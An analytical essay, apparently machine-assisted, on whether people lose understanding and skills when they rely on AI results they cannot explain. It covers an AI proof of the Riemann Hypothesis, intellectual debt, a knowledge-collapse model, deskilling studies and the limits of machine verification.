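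The idea that people have an illusion of understanding fits some cases better than others. After the Riemann proof appeared, leading mathematicians said publicly that nobody fully understood it, so they were aware of the gap in their understanding. The illusion seems more likely with AlphaFold2 or a fluent machine-written report, because the output looks like the work of someone who understood the subject.

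### What people lose and gain

The most practical loss is the ability to apply an argument to new cases. In 1967 Christopher Hooley proved that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which the decimal expansion of 1/*p* repeats only after *p* − 1 digits, as 1/7 repeats after six. His proof is still conditional because it assumes a wider version of the Riemann Hypothesis than the one Alpöge proved. Someone who understood Alpöge's proof might be able to tell whether its method could be extended to the version Hooley needed. Everyone else can ask Claude to try, but they can't tell beforehand whether the attempt is promising.

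People can also lose their sense of what is important. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* explains that mathematicians who spend months on a proof learn from their failed attempts which steps are essential and which are technical details. Tao calls this knowledge the proof's "penumbra". Without it, readers may not know which parts of the proof to focus on. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites complaints that AI proofs dwell on trivial details. It also compares AI and human proofs of propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, and finds that more complex proofs are more likely to diverge. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that because AI can produce hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, the ability to judge which results matter will become scarcer than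 the ability to prove them.

Understanding also helps people notice mistakes. In an interview with Fortune (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that if someone claimed 131 times 137 was four million, he could reject the claim without a calculator, because two odd numbers never have an even product. In a formal proof, a checker catches mistakes better than any person. Even Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, published a false result and took more than ten years to find the error, as De Toffoli recounts. But people still have to notice when a formal statement is wrong, or when a prediction without a proof makes no sense.

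The gains are substantial too. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, puts the number of theorems that had depended on the unproved hypothesis in the hundreds. In 1976, for example, Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge's theorem removes that condition. (Mathematicians have had a fast test with no such assumption since 2002, but it is slower in practice.)

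An unexplained result can also raise questions that nobody would otherwise have thought to ask, such as why a chain of theta lifts should behave like repeated differentiation. How the losses compare with the gains depends a good deal on the kind of result:

| | The Riemann proof | AlphaFold2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lost: explanation** | Nobody can yet explain why the whole argument works | Biologists get a shape, but not the reason the protein folds into it |
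| **Lost: transfer to new cases** | People can't easily judge whether the method extends to the functions Hooley needed | Predictions can miss the effect of a mutation |
| **Lost: sense of importance** | Readers can't tell which of the many steps contain useful ideas | Probably little, because biologists often know which proteins matter to them |
| **Lost: error-spotting** | Little for the logical steps, which software checks better | More, because users depend on confidence scores and experiments |
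| **Gained: certainty** | More than for most published proofs | High accuracy on tested kinds of protein, but no certainty |
| **Gained: coverage** | The generalized hypothesis for all Dirichlet L-functions | More than 200 million predicted structures |
| **Gained: theorems freed from an unproved assumption** | Hundreds of conditional results | None |
| **Gained: new questions** | Why theta lifts imitate multiplicity, and how far the method extends | What proteins with newly predicted shapes do in the cell |

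## The view that reliance on unexplained results does harm over time

Some people accept that relying on a single unexplained result can be harmless, but worry about what happens when it becomes a habit. Nobody would be worse off for accepting the Riemann Hypothesis because software had certified a proof, and a biologist loses nothing by looking up one of AlphaFold2's predicted protein shapes. But thousands of such results might interact in ways that nobody can foresee, and people might stop learning things they need to know to notice mistakes or discover anything new.

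### Intellectual debt

In *Intellectual Debt*, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain says that people take on this debt when they use an answer before anyone knows why it works. His first example is Provigil, a drug that keeps people awake by an unknown mechanism, according to its leaflet. Drug companies have long tested substances by trial and error, and regulators can approve a drug that works even if no one can explain why. Like borrowing money, this is often sensible, because patients benefit now and scientists may find the explanation later, though sometimes they never do. Zittrain thinks machine learning extends the use of unexplained answers to almost every field.

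He adapted the idea of intellectual debt from "technical debt", the engineers' term for the extra work that quick fixes create later by making a system more complicated. In 2012, for example, a routine software patch at the Royal Bank of Scotland left millions of customers unable to withdraw money or make payments, and the bank needed days to work out what had gone wrong. Unlike technical debt, which usually belongs to whoever runs the system, intellectual debt can also build up between systems whose owners have never dealt with each other.

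Zittrain has three worries about leaving results unexplained. First, people who don't know why a system works can't easily predict where it will fail. In an early demonstration, MIT students imperceptibly altered a photo of a cat, and Google's image classifier labeled it guacamole with complete confidence. Second, systems will increasingly take in one another's unexplained outputs. Third, companies may be satisfied with answers that work, and if research funding follows them, fewer scientists will look for the missing theories.

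### Two sensible programs that failed together

Zittrain's example of systems that act on each other's outputs is the pricing of a used book about fly genetics. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen heard from a student that the cheapest copy on Amazon cost just over $1.7 million and the next cheapest $2.1 million. Eisen worked out that both prices kept rising because seller A always charged 0.9983 times seller B's price, while B charged 1.27059 times A's.

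Either rule works well against a rival with a fixed price. If the rival charges $50, A's rule gives $49.92, just below it. B's rule gives $63.53. Eisen guessed that B needed the margin because it didn't have the book and planned to buy A's copy if a customer ordered one. But when the two programs respond to each other, each round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.27059, or about 1.268. A book that started at $50 would pass $1.7 million after 44 rounds, or about six weeks at one round a day.

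Testing either program alone wouldn't have revealed the problem, because it came from the product of the two numbers, and neither seller knew the other's. This was a mild case, since the prices were obviously absurd and the rules were simple enough for Eisen to work out from them. If two opaque models had interacted in the same way to produce slightly wrong credit scores, people might not have noticed, and they would have had no simple rules to inspect.

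The number of possible interactions also grows much faster than the number of systems. Ten systems make 45 pairs, but a thousand make 499,500. Zittrain says that the number of tests needed to find bad drug interactions grows exponentially, which is true if combinations of more than two drugs can also cause trouble. Doctors discover many interactions only after a drug is on sale. Most pairs of systems will never affect each other, so these counts overstate the danger. Still, this is a good argument that a thousand unexplained results can do more than a thousand times as much harm as one.

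The argument is much weaker for formal proofs. If two theorems follow from the same consistent axioms, nobody can derive a falsehood by combining them. Intellectual debt of this kind is therefore mainly a problem for predictions, recommendations and programs that act on the world.

### How shared knowledge can erode while decisions improve

Even if the systems never interfere with each other, people may respond to good answers by learning less. Hila argues that reliable answers from language models give people less reason to understand a subject, and that people who give up understanding become less able to carry out their professional and civic duties. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) build an economic model of a similar idea in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*.

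In the model, each person makes a decision that depends on two kinds of knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge about diseases and specific knowledge about her patient. The specific knowledge is worthless without the general kind, because a doctor who observes the symptoms but doesn't understand the disease can't treat it.

Learning takes effort, and that effort both teaches people about their own case and adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets her program working again, and if she writes up the solution on a public forum, others can use it. But she gains almost nothing from her contribution to general knowledge, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.

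General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Acemoglu and colleagues measure the stock of shared knowledge by its precision, *X*, so that 1/*X* is how uncertain the community is. The next period's precision, *X*′, is given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *cE*) + *Σ*²

Here *E* is everyone's total effort, *c* is how much each unit of effort adds to shared knowledge, and *Σ*² is how much uncertainty the changing world adds. If people stop learning, *E* is zero and *X* shrinks every period.

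AI then gives each person advice about her specific case. She gains more from making extra effort herself when *X* is high, just as details about a patient are more useful to a doctor who understands diseases. But if the AI is accurate, it has already told her most of what she would have found out, so the extra effort gains her less. As AI advice improves, people therefore make less effort, and the next generation inherits less general knowledge.

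For any given stock of shared knowledge, the AI's advice makes people better off, since they could always ignore it. The harm comes later, because the stock ends up smaller. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a technical assumption, that long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some level of accuracy, which may be zero, and falls beyond it.

How far knowledge erodes depends on the elasticity of effort, which is roughly the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. The critical value is 4 because, when *X* is small, the effort needed to maintain it is proportional to *X*², while the effort people choose is proportional to *X* raised to half the elasticity. If *X* halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people still make half as much effort as before, so the stock can recover. With an elasticity of 6,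 they make only an eighth as much, and the stock keeps shrinking.

Below the critical value, shared general knowledge therefore settles at a lower but positive level. Above it, a community whose general knowledge falls below a tipping point drifts towards having none. If the AI is accurate enough, this happens however much the community starts with. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "knowledge collapse". The AI's advice about specific cases is still excellent, but nobody has the general knowledge to use it.

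### What the model assumes

The model is purely theoretical, and nobody has measured the elasticity that determines whether collapse is possible. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critical appraisal, raises this as one of its five objections. With an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third, which is a strong response. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that requirements such as minimum years of medical training make effort less elastic, so collapse seems less likely in medicine than in a field people learn by choice.

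The model also assumes that people get no reward for adding to general knowledge. This is fairly realistic for a programmer who answers strangers' questions online, but much less so for a scientist, who gets jobs and prestige by publishing discoveries.

The basic version of the model assumes that AI produces no general knowledge of its own, which is no longer true in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues drop this assumption in an extension, and give formal proof checking as an example of a field where AI can produce something new. Shared knowledge then can't fall to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it. But *X* measures how accurate shared information is, and a theorem that nobody understands would presumably count in full, so the extension is less reassuring to people who care about understanding.

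In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people who make one choice about effort and never overlap with the next generation. Robbins argues that adding older people who pass on what they know would change the results about stability. The objection is reasonable because teaching is a large part of how knowledge survives. But teachers need pupils who think learning is worth the effort, so overlapping generations might not solve the problem.

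The model implies an odd policy in which a regulator deliberately makes AI advice less accurate, after a temporary ban if people first need to rebuild the shared stock of knowledge. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) presents both phases as necessary, but in the paper the ban is needed only if the stock starts too low. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls the remedy politically infeasible. That seems right, at least in medicine, where a patient could reasonably object to her doctor getting worse advice for the sake of future patients.

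Pooling people's knowledge more effectively is a more attractive option, because in the model it always raises welfare. But the method of pooling may matter. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, finds in another model that replacing specialized local AI systems with a single global one worsens people's learning on at least one subject.

Some evidence suggests that people are contributing less. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions. This fits the model, but the number of posts doesn't measure what programmers know. Some may have asked a chatbot questions that the forum had already answered.

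### Endoscopists working without AI

More direct evidence about skills comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Some endoscopists now use software that marks possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland that had introduced it. The study covered only procedures done without the software, in the three months before and the three months after it came into routine use.

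According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The review found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skills in this way.

The study wasn't randomized, so something else could have caused the drop. If doctors tended to use the software on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. Budzyń and colleagues still found a drop after adjusting for other factors, but such adjustments can miss relevant differences between patients. The study also can't show whether the endoscopists' skill would have recovered, or whether patients were worse off overall, since the software may have found extra adenomas in the procedures that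 used it.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using the software, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced ones did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced group's final rate wasn't significantly different from its initial rate.

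The two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the software in other procedures, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the software, since it didn't improve their results. The Norwegian trial had weaknesses too, because it had no comparison group, it counted polyps by estimated size rather than confirmed adenomas, and three of the less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Hospitals that adopt such software usually mean to keep it, so the Polish study is closer to the situation most endoscopists will be in.

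### Developers learning with AI

The Polish endoscopists seemed to lose a skill they already had, but people can also fail to acquire one. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 mostly junior software developers who regularly used Python but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. They randomly assigned the developers to complete two coding tasks in Trio with or without an AI assistant, then gave them a quiz.

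The developers with AI scored 17% lower. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gives the effect size as 0.738 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010), which is fairly large, and reports that AI didn't save a significant amount of time. The study found deficits in conceptual understanding, reading code and debugging.

InfoQ (2026) reports that developers in the AI group who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Anthropic, where the research took place, suggests that people can use AI to build their understanding as they work. But the developers chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked conceptual questions may have been more curious or skilled to begin with, so the experiment can't show that the questions caused the higher scores.

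Because the assignment was random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study. But it measured what people remembered right after one short session, so it can't show whether the gap would last for months or whether developers with AI would catch up after using Trio in a few real projects. According to Engineer's Codex, the assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model might save much more time, which could make using AI more attractive without helping people learn more.

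Chuma and colleagues cite both studies as signs of the problem they see in proofs that nobody understands. The connection is rather loose, because an endoscopist can see the growth that the software has marked, and a developer can read the code. The studies support the worry that people lose skills, or fail to gain them, when a machine does part of their work, whether or not anyone can explain the machine's results.

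### The aspirin reply

Aspirin is a counterexample to this view, as Zittrain himself notes. He dates its discovery to 1897 and the explanation of how it works to 1995. But pharmacologists had much of the explanation by 1971, when John Vane showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain and inflammation. Even by then, people had taken aspirin for more than 70 years without knowing why it worked, and most were better off for it.

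Societies have also let many skills lapse without much harm, such as working out square roots by hand. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will make people forgetful. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* uses the long record of such alarms to argue against Acemoglu and colleagues. The record is a good reason to be sceptical of predictions of collapse, but it can't settle the matter, because the earlier inventions didn't produce new arguments and make recommendations about individual cases.

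The aspirin reply is strongest when people can quickly see whether a result works. Someone with a headache knows within an hour or so, and doctors can compare thousands of patients. Rare harms take longer to find. Studies linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome only in the early 1980s. The syndrome is a dangerous illness of the brain and liver in children recovering from viral infections. Researchers found the link by comparing patients, without needing to know the mechanism. Statistics can therefore partly replace an explanation, but only if somebody collects them. If a hospital withholds a treatment because of a patient's risk score, nobody finds out how the treatment would have affected her.

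Letting a skill lapse is safe if the replacement will be available whenever people need it, or if enough people keep the skill to teach it again. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The Academy could bring the training back because other people still knew how to navigate this way.

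The reply is weakest for the skills people need to supervise the machine. A developer who never learns to debug would struggle to judge AI-written code, and checking it with a second AI helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes. Without these skills, people who are already inclined to accept a machine's output would have even less basis for rejecting it.

Zittrain thinks people should still use helpful answers they can't explain, and says that only a pedant would turn down a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. He proposes a collective "balance sheet" recording where people rely on answers without a theory. Companies might have to deposit copies of some of their data and algorithms so that academics could look for explanations where the lack of one seemed most dangerous. This would help researchers decide what to study first, but it might not reveal problems like the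 one with the fly book. Even if both sellers had registered their pricing rules accurately, somebody would still have had to think of multiplying the two numbers.

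## Whether people come to understand machine results later

A missing explanation would matter much less if somebody usually supplied one within a few months. According to HeadTopics' *AIによるリーマン予想証明の可能性と人間的理解のジレンマ*, Daniel Litt says people might fail to understand a machine's proof either because nobody has explained it well or because it is too complex for a person to get through in a lifetime. In the first case, he expects many mathematicians to work out what it means, with AI helping them. In the second, he thinks they would be surer of something they already strongly believed, but their lives as mathematicians wouldn't change much.

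It is hard to tell whether a proof has only been badly explained or has no clear explanation. Finding a clear explanation would settle the question, but if people fail for years, somebody may still find a better argument later. Nobody knows, for example, whether the four-colour theorem has a conceptually clear proof. Tao points out that none has been found in the fifty years since the computer proof.

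### Proofs that people have explained

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that a slightly skewed square grid was close to the best arrangement. An OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. Nine outside mathematicians verified, shortened and commented on the proof in a companion paper, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. One of them, Will Sawin, told Gizmodo for *An OpenAI Model Disproved a Famous Math Conjecture* that he spent a weekend thinking about it and by Monday had decided to write a paper improving the result. Quanta Magazine reports that people substantially improved it within weeks. This is good evidence that they understood it, because improving a result usually takes more than following its proof.

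The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is the clearest example of what an explanation adds. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, date the announcement to 20 July, and Tao posted *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* on his blog What's new (2026) the next day. The conjecture is, in effect, that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. The announced counterexample was a formula of degree seven with three points that it sends to the same place, and the formula gives no hint of why it works.

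Tao's explanation starts with multiplying a linear polynomial *L* = *az* + *bw* by a quadratic *Q* in the same variables to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three could have been *L*. So three different pairs give the same cubic, and no map can recover the pair from the cubic everywhere. But if *L* and *Q* have no root in common, changing the cubic slightly moves its roots only slightly, and you can still tell which one belongs to *L*. You can therefore undo the multiplication locally but not globally, a combination the conjecture ruled out.

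*L* and *Q* have five coefficients in total, and Tao imposes two conditions, which leaves three dimensions. Working back through his coordinates shows that the three mysterious points are the three ways of choosing *L* from the factors of *w*(*z* − *w*/2)(*z* + *w*/2).

The pairs that satisfy both conditions form a curved space, and the counterexample works only if a polynomial change of coordinates turns that space into ordinary three-dimensional (complex) space. Tao shows by calculation that this surprising change of coordinates exists, but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. What's new (2026) lists his next post of this kind for 6 August, and that post's title describes it as only a "partial digestion" of a counterexample to another conjecture.

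The proof of the "quasi-Riemann" result in OpenAI's October release was longer. The result states that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above some fixed number less than 1. kwnorton (2026) explains in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* that one manuscript claims this for 7/8 and another for the weaker 11/12, while the full hypothesis needs ½. Superinteressante reports that the paper had 49 pages and that, a few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł said he had summarized the argument in half a page. He also called OpenAI's papers on the result "horribly written".

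Radziwiłł was unusually well placed to do this, because the proof drew on techniques he and Alexander Dunn had developed earlier. Half a page is presumably enough only for readers who already know those techniques. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026) that the proof combines many things people had already "toyed with". Such a proof should be among the easier ones to absorb, but on 22 October Dunn and others were still reviewing the 11/12 manuscript, though Dunn believed it was correct.

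Other AI proofs have remained hard to understand for longer. In September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page solution to the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Two weeks later, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He complained that it didn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He thought it could help the field after serious rewriting, so he seems to place it in the first of Litt's categories.

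How quickly people understand a proof also depends a lot on who is trying. In August, two mathematicians at Anthropic studied a Claude paper on the zeros of the zeta function and restated its proof concisely for experts. That month Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine tried to read a Claude paper, possibly the same one, on a problem related to the Riemann Hypothesis, and gave up after two hours. Henry Yuen had proved a weaker version of another OpenAI result in 2016, and the AI's proof started where his paper left off. He still wrote in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that he expected to need "some time to digest it".

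### Where the guides to the Riemann proof stop

Michael Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the Riemann proof on 21 November, the day after Alpöge released it, and a 265-page version the next day. He wrote the guide with the AI systems Claude, Codex and Gemini. An illustrated guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes the plan. The argument first uses the theta lifts and other tools from number theory to set an upper bound on certain sums over the primes throughout long stretches of the number line. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than ½ would push those sums above the bound somewhere in such a stretch, so no such zero exists. A known symmetry of the function then rules out nontrivial zeros with real part less than ½.

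Mathematicians understand the second and third steps well, but the upper bound is much harder. Rubinstein (2026) says in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his guide reduces the bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses and proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis from a similar estimate, but doesn't derive the arithmetic bound it needs. Both accounts seem to stop at roughly the same place, and a reader of either has to trust the Lean code for the hardest part.

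The more complete accounts are long. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a 1,687-page account by the rh-lean-roadmap project and a 1,155-page account by Bartosz Naskręcki. AI did a significant part of the work on both, and nobody had finished an independent human review. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London expects that mathematicians working together could produce a readable version of under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000, according to WIRED's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*. Alpöge expects the argument to be "massively simplified" and says he intends to understand it, speak about it and write it up properly.

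The range of mathematics in the proof could be as much of an obstacle to understanding it as its length. Tao's first impression was that it uses the full power of modern developments in arithmetic geometry and the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures connecting distant areas of mathematics. Few people know all of that. Mathematicians could divide the proof among themselves, as Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, suggests for proofs of this kind. They might then understand every part between them without any one person understanding the whole.

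On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a further class of zeta functions. A check the next day confirmed that the code compiles, given three assumptions the company had declared, but someone still had to confirm that these assumptions match the published theorems they cite. Hills counts adapting an argument to new cases as one sign of understanding. The extension is evidence of human understanding only if people did the adapting, though, and it is unclear how much of it they did.

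These events show that people can quickly produce summaries, maps and shorter code while the central step remains unexplained. They all happened within two weeks, which is too short a time to show that the gap is permanent.

### What chess and Go players learned

Games offer a longer record, because programs overtook the best players years ago. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess entirely by playing against itself. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the numbers it uses to represent positions for patterns that matched concepts people lacked. They kept a concept only if it showed up more clearly in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, and if a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new positions after training on examples of the concept.

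Four grandmasters then attempted chess puzzles based on these concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's preferred moves for those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the new puzzles, by about 6 to 42 percentage points.

So the grandmasters had apparently learned something they could apply to positions they hadn't seen. But each attempted only a few dozen puzzles, so the smallest gain probably came from a single extra correct answer. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been slightly easier. The researchers had also discarded every concept that failed their teachability test, so the study shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but not how many.

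Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. Using a superhuman program and 58 billion simulated game patterns, they compared the player's chance of winning after each move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of human moves changed little for decades and then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also departed from previously recorded play more often, and their new moves tended to be better than earlier players' new moves had been.

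The Go study has a far larger sample than the chess one, but it is less clear what the players learned. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues examined about 750,000 professional moves from 2015 to 2019 and found that the improvement was greatest early in the game. Early positions recur often, so players can memorize the replies a program recommends without knowing why they are strong. The increase in new moves makes pure copying less likely, but players could have found those moves with a program at home.

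Go players also had advantages that readers of an AI proof lack. They could quickly try a program's idea in a game and see whether they could handle the positions that followed. They could use the program to analyze any position, and learning from it helped them win more games. A mathematician can't test her understanding of a proof so easily, and she may get little credit for understanding somebody else's theorem.

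### Talks, newcomers and reading time

Mathematicians normally learn a new argument by asking its author about it. Tao has observed that this often doesn't happen with problems solved by AI. According to Chuma and colleagues' summary of his remarks, the people who prompted the AI can't answer questions about the result or give talks on it, so there are fewer seminars, workshops and collaborations, and few newcomers join the field. Researchers also keep promising open questions to themselves for fear that someone else will solve them first. In a guest post on Tao's blog, Grant Sanderson wrote that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem."

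Tao divides mathematical work into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having the community digest it, and building it into theory and teaching. He thinks AI and Lean speed up the first two but can't do the other three alone. If he is right, the number of results that have been verified but not yet explained will grow.

Tao's observation about follow-up work is an experienced mathematician's impression, not a count. The unit-distance result is an exception, and many of the AI results are too recent to have had much follow-up. AI may also have solved problems that few people were working on, which would have attracted little attention whoever solved them. But the incentives he describes are plausible, since mathematicians may be less willing to publish a good question if someone with an AI system might answer it within days. Ankur Moitra of MIT suggests that what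 mathematicians value could change as solving problems becomes easier. Rewarding good explanations more might reverse some of the decline.

A rough calculation shows how much reading time could limit understanding. Suppose that the 719 manuscripts left in the October release average 30 pages, which is a guess, and that a specialist needs an hour to read a page carefully. One careful reading of everything would take

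719 × 30 × 1 hour = 21,570 hours,

or almost 11 years of 2,000 working hours. A 30-page manuscript would take its reader 30 hours, about ten times as long as the model's average of three hours per result.

Eleven years of one person's work is not much for a whole profession. Reviewers and databases already handle more than 100,000 new mathematical publications a year, many of which hardly anybody reads. If AI companies released a collection this size every week, about 560 people would have to work full time to read each manuscript carefully once. There are easily that many mathematicians, but only a handful may know enough to read a given paper at that speed. Even a specialist may finish one careful reading without an explanation she could teach.

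People may therefore never catch up with machine results as a whole, even if they eventually understand any particular one. If *r* results arrive each year and people come to understand only *a* of them, where *a* is smaller than *r*, the backlog grows by *r* − *a* a year and the share understood tends towards *a*/*r*. If weekly releases produced about 37,000 manuscripts a year and people came to understand 3,700 of them, that share would be a tenth.

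How bad this is depends on which tenth people choose. Most people would have little reason to study yet another proof of a minor theorem. Famous results have received intense attention so far, which suggests that people will explain many of the results they care about. But a valuable idea could easily be in an obscure paper, and a reader who can't tell the important steps from the routine ones is unlikely to find it.

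### Whether AI can write the explanations

People are more likely to come to understand machine results if AI can make each one much quicker to understand. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind expects AI to become better than people at interpreting and explaining proofs as well as finding them. He says that language models have patiently explained things in his own field that he didn't know. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales asks a model for the new ideas and overall picture in AI papers rather than reading them directly, then tries to fill in the details himself. Tao also used a chatbot to discuss the Jacobian counterexample and check some of his calculations.

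All three are experts who can notice errors in an explanation. Other readers may miss them, and Lean can't check an explanation in ordinary prose. A model could even explain a different argument from the one the software certified. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who studied the paper might then understand an argument that nobody had formally checked.

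Readers can also feel satisfied without having understood much. Before language models were common, Lara Alcock and colleagues at Loughborough University studied proofs with recorded commentary and highlighting that directed students' attention to each step. Students liked these proofs, but in a later test they remembered less than students who had read the proof on the page. The commentary may have spared them some of the effort that would have helped them learn.

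Asking readers whether an explanation helped is therefore a poor test. In 2012, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues proposed a better one, which asks students to justify individual claims in a proof, summarize its main idea, divide it into parts and apply its method elsewhere. Someone who was only satisfied with Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample could probably repeat that three pairs give the same cubic. If she had understood it, she could also work out that four pairs give the same product when *L* multiplies a cubic instead of a quadratic, because a typical quartic has four linear factors. She could also explain that *L* and *Q* mustn't share a root because, after a small change to the cubic, you could no longer tell which of two nearby roots belonged to *L*.

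Researchers could test AI explanations by randomly giving mathematicians from a neighbouring field the original paper, an AI explanation or a human expert's explanation. The readers would rate their own understanding, then answer new questions without AI, immediately and again a month later. If an explanation raised people's ratings but not their scores, it would have satisfied them without helping them understand. The researchers could also put a false step into some of the explanations and see who noticed.

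### Observations that would settle the question

The October release is convenient to study because it is large and has a fixed date. Somebody could follow its 372 families of results and record when a person outside OpenAI first explains each one and answers questions about it unaided. If the share that people can explain keeps rising for several years, the gap is mostly a delay. If it levels off at a tenth while new collections keep arriving, most of the gap is probably permanent. A random sample of the families would be enough and would avoid judging the collection by its famous theorems.

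One could test Tao's observation by matching problems that AI solved with problems of similar age and prominence that people solved, then counting the later talks, papers and authors new to the subject. The matching would be difficult, but even a rough count would be better evidence than anyone has now. The count should separate papers that use only the theorem from papers that use ideas in its proof, since people can cite a result indefinitely without understanding it.

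The Riemann proof tests whether people can understand one difficult argument when they badly want to. If, within a few years, several mathematicians can teach the upper bound to graduate students, and the students can adapt it to a new case without AI, the proof was only badly explained. If nobody can do that after ten years, despite better AI explanations and much attention, it will be reasonable to suspect that the proof belongs in Litt's second category. Even then, somebody might find a shorter argument.

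## Whether machine checks can replace a human reader

The Riemann proof was unusually easy for software to check, because one sentence states exactly what it has to prove. Most AI output has no such statement. For example, nobody can write down exactly what would make a review of drug trials correct or legal advice good. Software can therefore take over more or less of a reader's work depending on what it can compare the output with.

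### From formal specifications to advice

Here are five kinds of output, roughly in order from the easiest for a machine to check to the hardest:

1. Formally specified code. A specification states in a formal language what a program must do, and a proof checker can establish that the program does it for every possible input. But the specification may be wrong. If it requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.
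2. Code with tests. Each test runs the program on a particular input and compares the result with the expected one. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.
3. Quantitative predictions. The outcome eventually shows how good a prediction was, though often too late for whoever relied on it. If the forecast is a 70% chance of rain, one dry day doesn't show that it was wrong, so people need many forecasts to judge the forecaster.
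4. Empirical papers. Software can rerun an analysis and catch arithmetic mistakes. It is much harder to automate a check of whether the data suited the question, or whether the conclusion follows from the results.
5. Advice and other prose. Software can confirm that a quotation is accurate or that a cited source exists. For most of the rest, the only machine check is another AI model's opinion.

The order isn't strict. A forecasting system with ten thousand past predictions may be easier to judge than a program with three tests.

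### Tests that reject good code or accept bad code

Code with tests is a strong candidate for machine checking, but the tests are often faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. A model reads a bug description and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI compiled the set in 2024, with three engineers screening every candidate problem. In February 2026 it published an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved, with at least six engineers reviewing each one.

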